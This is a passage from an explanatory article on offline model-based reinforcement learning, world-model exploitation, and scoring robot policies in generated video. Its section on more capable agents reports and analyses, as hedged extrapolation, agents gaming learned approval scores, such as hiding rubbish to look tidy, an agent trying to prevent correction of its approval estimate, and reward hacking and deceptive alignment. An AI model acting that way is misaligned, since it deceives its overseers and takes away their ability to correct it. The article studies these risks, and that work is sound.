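| Runner, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Average of all nine logs | 96.7 | 38.5 | 96.0 |

Short rollouts cause this. Suppose every recorded position of a robot's hand is within 20 centimetres of the centre of the table, the hand moves at most 5 centimetres per step, and rollouts last five steps. The hand can then get more than 40 centimetres from the centre only on the last step. Training uses the value of such a position to update the value of the position before it, but no rollout continues from there, so training never updates its own value. Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach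 states.

If the value function overrates an edge state, the policy moves towards it. The values of states along the way rise, and because a neural network generalises, the edge state's value tends to rise with them, which raises their values further in the next round of updates. The effect resembles the hallucinated values in Borderworld, except that these edge states are possible.

In the tests, estimated values grew beyond ten billion. For the walker, average rewards of about 4 per step correspond to a value of only about 400. Predicted rewards along the learned model's rollouts closely matched the true ones (3.96 and 3.96 for the walker, 2.37 and 2.44 for the hopper), so the policy was not finding false rewards in the model.

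The most direct evidence comes from a small two-dimensional environment where training failed in the same way. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states during training, completely fixed the failure. RAVL, the proposed practical remedy, trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate. It needs no penalty for model uncertainty and scores about as well with the true dynamics as with a learned model.

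Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked mainly by accident, because uncertainty is usually high in the places where rollouts end. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates was only 0.27 to 0.49 in three tests. The researchers also point out that models of these benchmark robots are unusually accurate over short rollouts. Model error may therefore matter much more for a robot hand filmed by a camera. For harder tasks based on images, they kept a penalty for model uncertainty alongside their own method.

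Still, poor real performance after training in a model does not by itself show that the policy exploited the model. An engineer can find the cause by comparing the imagined rewards with real ones. If the imagined rewards are too high, the model or the reward function is at fault. If they are accurate but the value estimates are far larger than such rewards could add up to, the value function is at fault, and a better model won't help. The Doom agent's tricks are still clear cases of exploitation, because Ha and Schmidhuber scored whole rollouts and used no value function.

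### Long rollouts without pessimism

If short rollouts put too much weight on the value function, longer ones should reduce that weight. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called NEUBAY. It has no uncertainty penalty and no fixed limit on rollout length. A rollout continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do for any step in the log. In most of the 1,000-step tasks, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

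The policy learns to resolve uncertainty instead of avoiding it. The software trains 100 models and uses only one for each rollout, so the simulated world stays consistent throughout the rollout. The policy has a memory of the rollout so far, which lets it infer which version of the world it is in and adapt.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A policy with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the second. Suppose an adaptive policy needs ten plays to judge the second machine. If that machine pays out 10% of the time, the policy loses 4 payouts on average by testing it. If it pays out 90% of the time, the policy gains 40 on average by testing it and then staying with it. The ten test plays would not be worth the risk if a single failure could injure someone,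 and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best model-based rival that uses pessimism.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL walking and running (12 logs) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walking and running (9 logs) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Handling objects (6 logs) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
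| Finding a way through a maze (6 logs) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On the first group, MOPO scored 70.3 and MOBILE 80.0. This MOPO score comes from later tests and isn't comparable with the 36.7 above. NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 logs, though only three of those leads were statistically significant. It did best on logs of poor or varied behaviour and worst on narrow ones. On one narrow hopper log, it scored 54.2 while the best rival scored 110.8. NEUBAY's results show that pessimism isn't necessary for good results, but the best pessimistic methods still score higher on average.

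Good performance depended on long rollouts. When Ni and colleagues made the stopping rule stricter, ending rollouts once disagreement reached the level that 1% of recorded steps exceed, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 45.1. When the threshold was the level that 10% of steps exceed, it fell to 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, value estimates rose far above real performance, which largely fits Sims and colleagues' explanation.

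This is consistent with the poor results of MBPO's 200-step rollouts, which had a fixed length, while NEUBAY stops a rollout where its models become unreliable. Its models also rescale their internal features at every step. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the predicted state drifts at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without this rescaling, predictions in one test diverged after about ten steps. Using 5 models instead of 100 lowered the average D4RL score to 65.9.

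The effect of adding a penalty to the same system depends strongly on the task. A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. When the penalty weight λ was chosen separately for each log, the score on the narrow hopper log rose from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, the method had any success on only four logs, and even the smallest penalty cut its average on those from 43.2 to 5.0.

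Both approaches still need real tests. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each log by running the finished policies in the true environment, as is common for the methods they compared against. An engineer who can't safely run a new policy on the robot would have to choose those settings, or λ, without knowing which choice works.

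## What the problem means for more capable agents

Today, a robot that exploits errors in its world model usually just fails at its task. Its gripper might close on air, for example, and an engineer then collects more data. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, expect the same mechanism to cause serious harm once agents plan much better than they do now. Experiments support part of their argument, and the rest is extrapolation.

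### The argument from stronger search

The argument has five premises:

1. An agent picks the plan that scores highest in its own model, including plans it has never tried.
2. The model scores some unfamiliar plans far too highly.
3. A more capable agent compares more plans over longer horizons, so it finds rarer errors.
4. Some of these errors concern what people would approve of, or whether a plan is safe.
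5. Carrying out one such plan could do damage that no later correction repairs.

Experiments with robots and games, such as Tian and colleagues' planning tests, support the claims about search, and there is also some direct evidence about approval. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), planners chose robot actions using a score learned from human and synthetic preference labels. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, harder search kept or improved the return on every task except one, so the learned score caused most of the damage. The planner most quickly exploited a scorer trained on 300 human labels.

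The planner tries 256 variations on the plan of a policy that imitates demonstrations. On most tasks, varying the plan lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing by the learned score recovered only part of that loss. On the window task, variation reduced return by only 0.33 standard deviations and selection recovered 0.7 to 1.0, so the search raised return overall. The usual checks on held-out data did not reveal the problem, because a scorer has to be tested on the plans that the search will generate.

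These scorers judged small tasks such as opening a drawer, so applying the result to a general model of human approval is extrapolation. The claim about irreparable damage is also extrapolation.

Errors about approval are more worrying than errors about physics because an agent can carry out the plans built on them. If a robot's model is wrong about grip, the robot drops the cup and fails. But if the model is right about physics and wrongly predicts that people approve whenever a kitchen looks tidy, the robot can plan to hide the rubbish in a cupboard and succeed.

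The agent also has less reason to correct an error about approval than an error about physics. Dropped cups lower its score, so a better model of physics helps it. But a better estimate of approval would rule out its highest-scoring plan, and an agent that foresaw this correction might see it as a loss and try to prevent it. This last claim is a prediction about future agents and doesn't follow from any of the robot experiments.

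*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) argues that agents with world models are more capable of reward hacking and deceptive alignment because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training while pursuing another goal. The paper's experiment is narrower and tests how far a deliberate disturbance of the model's input persists through a rollout. The amplification ratio was 2.26 in one architecture and 0.65 in another. These results show that persistence depends on the design, but they are not evidence about deception.

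Exploiting model errors also limits what an agent can achieve, because searching a wrong model produces plans that work only in that model. When two chess engines play each other, both sometimes estimate that they are ahead, because each steers towards positions that its own evaluation overrates. An agent whose model is wrong about most things is mostly ineffective, so an agent is dangerous only if its model is otherwise accurate but wrong about what is safe or what people would approve of.

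A poor world model gives less protection against reward hacking if the agent can experiment. Companies, for example, find ways to pay less tax without a precise model of the tax authorities, by trying things and adjusting to the results.

### Whether an evaluation has to withstand every plan

Suppose an agent searches all possible plans for the one with the highest estimated diamond production. The evaluation has to be right about every plan the agent can come up with, including misleading ones. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not when the agent is searching for whatever passes the check. Even a panel of experts with thousands of years to study each plan might fail, because some plan could contain an argument that confuses them into giving it top marks.

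Some researchers accept this and conclude that engineers should not build agents this way. They compare two schoolchildren, one who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and one who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As they get cleverer, the first child has a reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement, while the second does not, because fooling her gets no work done. The second child's idea of hard work can be imprecise without causing disaster, since he isn't searching for the strangest thing that would fit it.

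This suggests that a planning agent that wants a real cup in its gripper has reason to distrust plans that look good only because of its own mistakes. How much that helps depends on what the agent knows about those mistakes. The model predicts 95% success for the hasty grasp and 80% for the careful one. The agent has only these predictions to judge which grasp will get a real cup, so it picks the hasty one, just as an agent that wants a high score would.

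If the agent keeps a record of its predictions and finds that unfamiliar plans have worked only half as often as predicted, it will value the hasty grasp at about 0.48 and choose the careful one instead. But an agent that has tried only familiar plans will have a record full of accurate predictions and no reason for doubt. The reply is therefore stronger against agents that deliberately look for flaws in an evaluation than against agents that make honest mistakes.

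Critics add that, however the agent thinks, a search or training process has strongly selected its plans. A proposal must therefore explain why that selection favours good outcomes. An agent with slightly wrong values might compete with people for resources even if it had no interest in tricking an evaluator. Engineers would still have to instil the right values in training, and the proponents' account of how to do that is speculative.

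### Better models, learned habits and real feedback

Optimists also expect better models to make smaller errors. If errors are independent and Gaussian, modest improvements are enough to offset the effect of searching more plans. Raising the number of plans from ten thousand to a hundred million increases the largest error by just under half on average, and making the model's errors a third smaller cancels that increase.

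Rare, large errors are harder to offset by improving the model. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but gets the model's highest score. A search over 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, and a search over ten million almost certainly includes one. If a better model makes the error a thousand times rarer, the larger search has only a 1% chance of including one, but a search over ten billion plans almost certainly does. To keep the risk from rising, the error rate has to fall as fast as the search grows, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about an error this rare from average accuracy.

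Many AI systems act from learned behavior and don't compare plans each time. If a network is trained only to predict what a person would do next, its training does little to push it toward extreme scores, so it is less likely to exploit errors in a world model. The lack of planning is much less reassuring for policies trained by reinforcement learning, because the training is itself a search and the policy keeps what the search found. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did no planning while it played, but it had learned movements that stopped the fireballs in its world model.

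Feedback from the real environment can correct an agent's exploitation of model errors only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible. Engineers could start with small trials, but these reveal little if the harm appears only at full scale.

They could also reject any plan unlike past experience. The detector would be another learned model whose errors the search could exploit, although its task is easier because it only has to identify new plans, not evaluate them. It would also reject good new plans, as MOPO's penalty ruled out lifting the cup by its handle.

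A check is more reliable if the system hasn't been optimised to pass it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely when the system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when a tool only inspects the system's internal workings. Even when a check is kept out of training, engineers still select for systems that pass it if they discard every system that fails and keep building new ones.

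### Scoring robot policies in generated video

Robotics researchers already face a mild version of this problem. Testing a policy on real robots is slow, so they run it in a video model and count the apparent successes. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) presents an early evaluator of this kind, later called WorldGym. It uses the language model GPT-4o to classify, from frames of each generated video, whether the robot completed the task.

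These scores were compared with results in the LIBERO simulator. Some of the video model's training data came from the original policy, and the other policies were copies of that policy with random noise added to their actions.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| Original, Object | 72% | 56% |
| Original, Goal | 56% | 28% |
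| Original, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The model correctly ranked the four groups of tasks and the three noisy policies, but it did not predict that the original policy would outperform the least noisy copy. Averaged over the four groups, the original succeeded about 67% of the time, and the model predicted 42%. The least noisy copy succeeded only 9% of the time, and the model predicted 50%. The margins of error are wide enough for the two predictions to be a tie, but the real success rates differed by more than 55 points. Random noise, without an optimiser searching for errors, was enough to take the policy into situations where the model tended to hallucinate success.

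GPT-4o rarely reported false successes when it judged recordings with known outcomes, so the video model was probably the main cause. *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues) later tested policies built for real robots. Success in the model correlated highly with real success, and the model preserved the ranking of policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). Generating realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

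In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind checked a version of its Veo 2 video model against more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects to handle. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least and the unfamiliar objects most. These episodes lasted eight seconds and people judged the videos, so the tests did not cover long rollouts or errors by a model acting as judge.

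The team also searched for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, a robot told to close a laptop shut it without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. Both behaviours occurred on the real robot when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. In this kind of search, missing a hazard is much worse than raising a false alarm, which only leads to an unnecessary real test. A few confirmed examples aren't enough to estimate how often the model misses a hazard.

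Scores from several 2026 evaluators reportedly correlate strongly with real success. The reported correlation is 0.88 for *PlayWorld* and 0.97 for WoVR+, the October follow-up to *WoVR*. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.99 between its scores for eight policies and a leaderboard based on real tests.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, with GPT-5 as the judge. In that test, the video model received the actions each policy had chosen in the real episodes. A policy acting inside the video could react to a hallucinated object and drift further from reality, but a replay of fixed actions can't show this.

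The errors can go in either direction. DeepMind's model underrated its policies, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. The judge can also add errors. In an example from *RoboWorld* (2026), a robot picks up the right object, which then vanishes because of a fault in the video, and a judge that can answer only yes or no records a failure. *RoboWorld*'s judge instead scores progress from 0 to 5 using the fixed cameras, and checks the wrist camera's view for video faults. This gives the policy credit for what it did before the fault.

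### Choosing the policy with the highest score

An evaluator can pick the better of two policies even if its scores for both are inaccurate. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) explains that the ranking depends on the difference between the two errors, so a model that underrates every policy by 30 points still ranks them correctly.

An evaluator whose errors differ across policies can rank the wrong one first. *PrimeSim* tested its own model and a comparison model on eight policies. The three best policies had true success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, but the comparison model predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%. It underrated the best policy by 18.3 points and the other two by less than 13, which put the best policy last of the three. Its predictions still had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rates across all eight policies. PrimeSim's model ranked all eight correctly.

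A high correlation between predicted and true success rates partly reflects how different the tested policies are. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model's errors are independent of those rates and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.97. If an engineer then uses the same model to choose among 50 late checkpoints of one policy, whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.37. On average, the winning checkpoint's predicted success rate is 12 points higher than a typical checkpoint's, but its true rate is less than 2 points higher.

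This calculation assumes that no checkpoint has learned to exploit the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the video.

Training a policy on the score puts much more pressure on the score than using it to choose among finished policies. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with WorldGym as the simulator and GPT-4o as the judge, then tested it on a real arm. For comparison, they trained another policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator.

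| Task | Original policy | Trained in WorldGym | Trained in SIMPLER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |

This is good evidence that optimising against a flawed video model and an imperfect judge need not ruin a policy. Sharma and colleagues even left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy. But their imagined rollouts lasted at most 40 steps. The result doesn't show what longer rollouts or much stronger optimisation would do.

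They also trained policies with edited images, new instructions or extra tasks. Success on a separate set of tasks rose from 74% to between 78% and 81%, but they measured this in WorldGym, the same world model they had used for training. A real improvement and better exploitation of the model would look the same in that test.

Sharma and colleagues warn that policies could exploit hallucinated physics, and they call for rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such policies where failures are dangerous. For tasks involving drawers or eggplants, fifty real trials each can provide those checks. If even one real trial is too dangerous, engineers may have to rely on the video model's score alone, and a policy trained to raise that score can score well without being safe.
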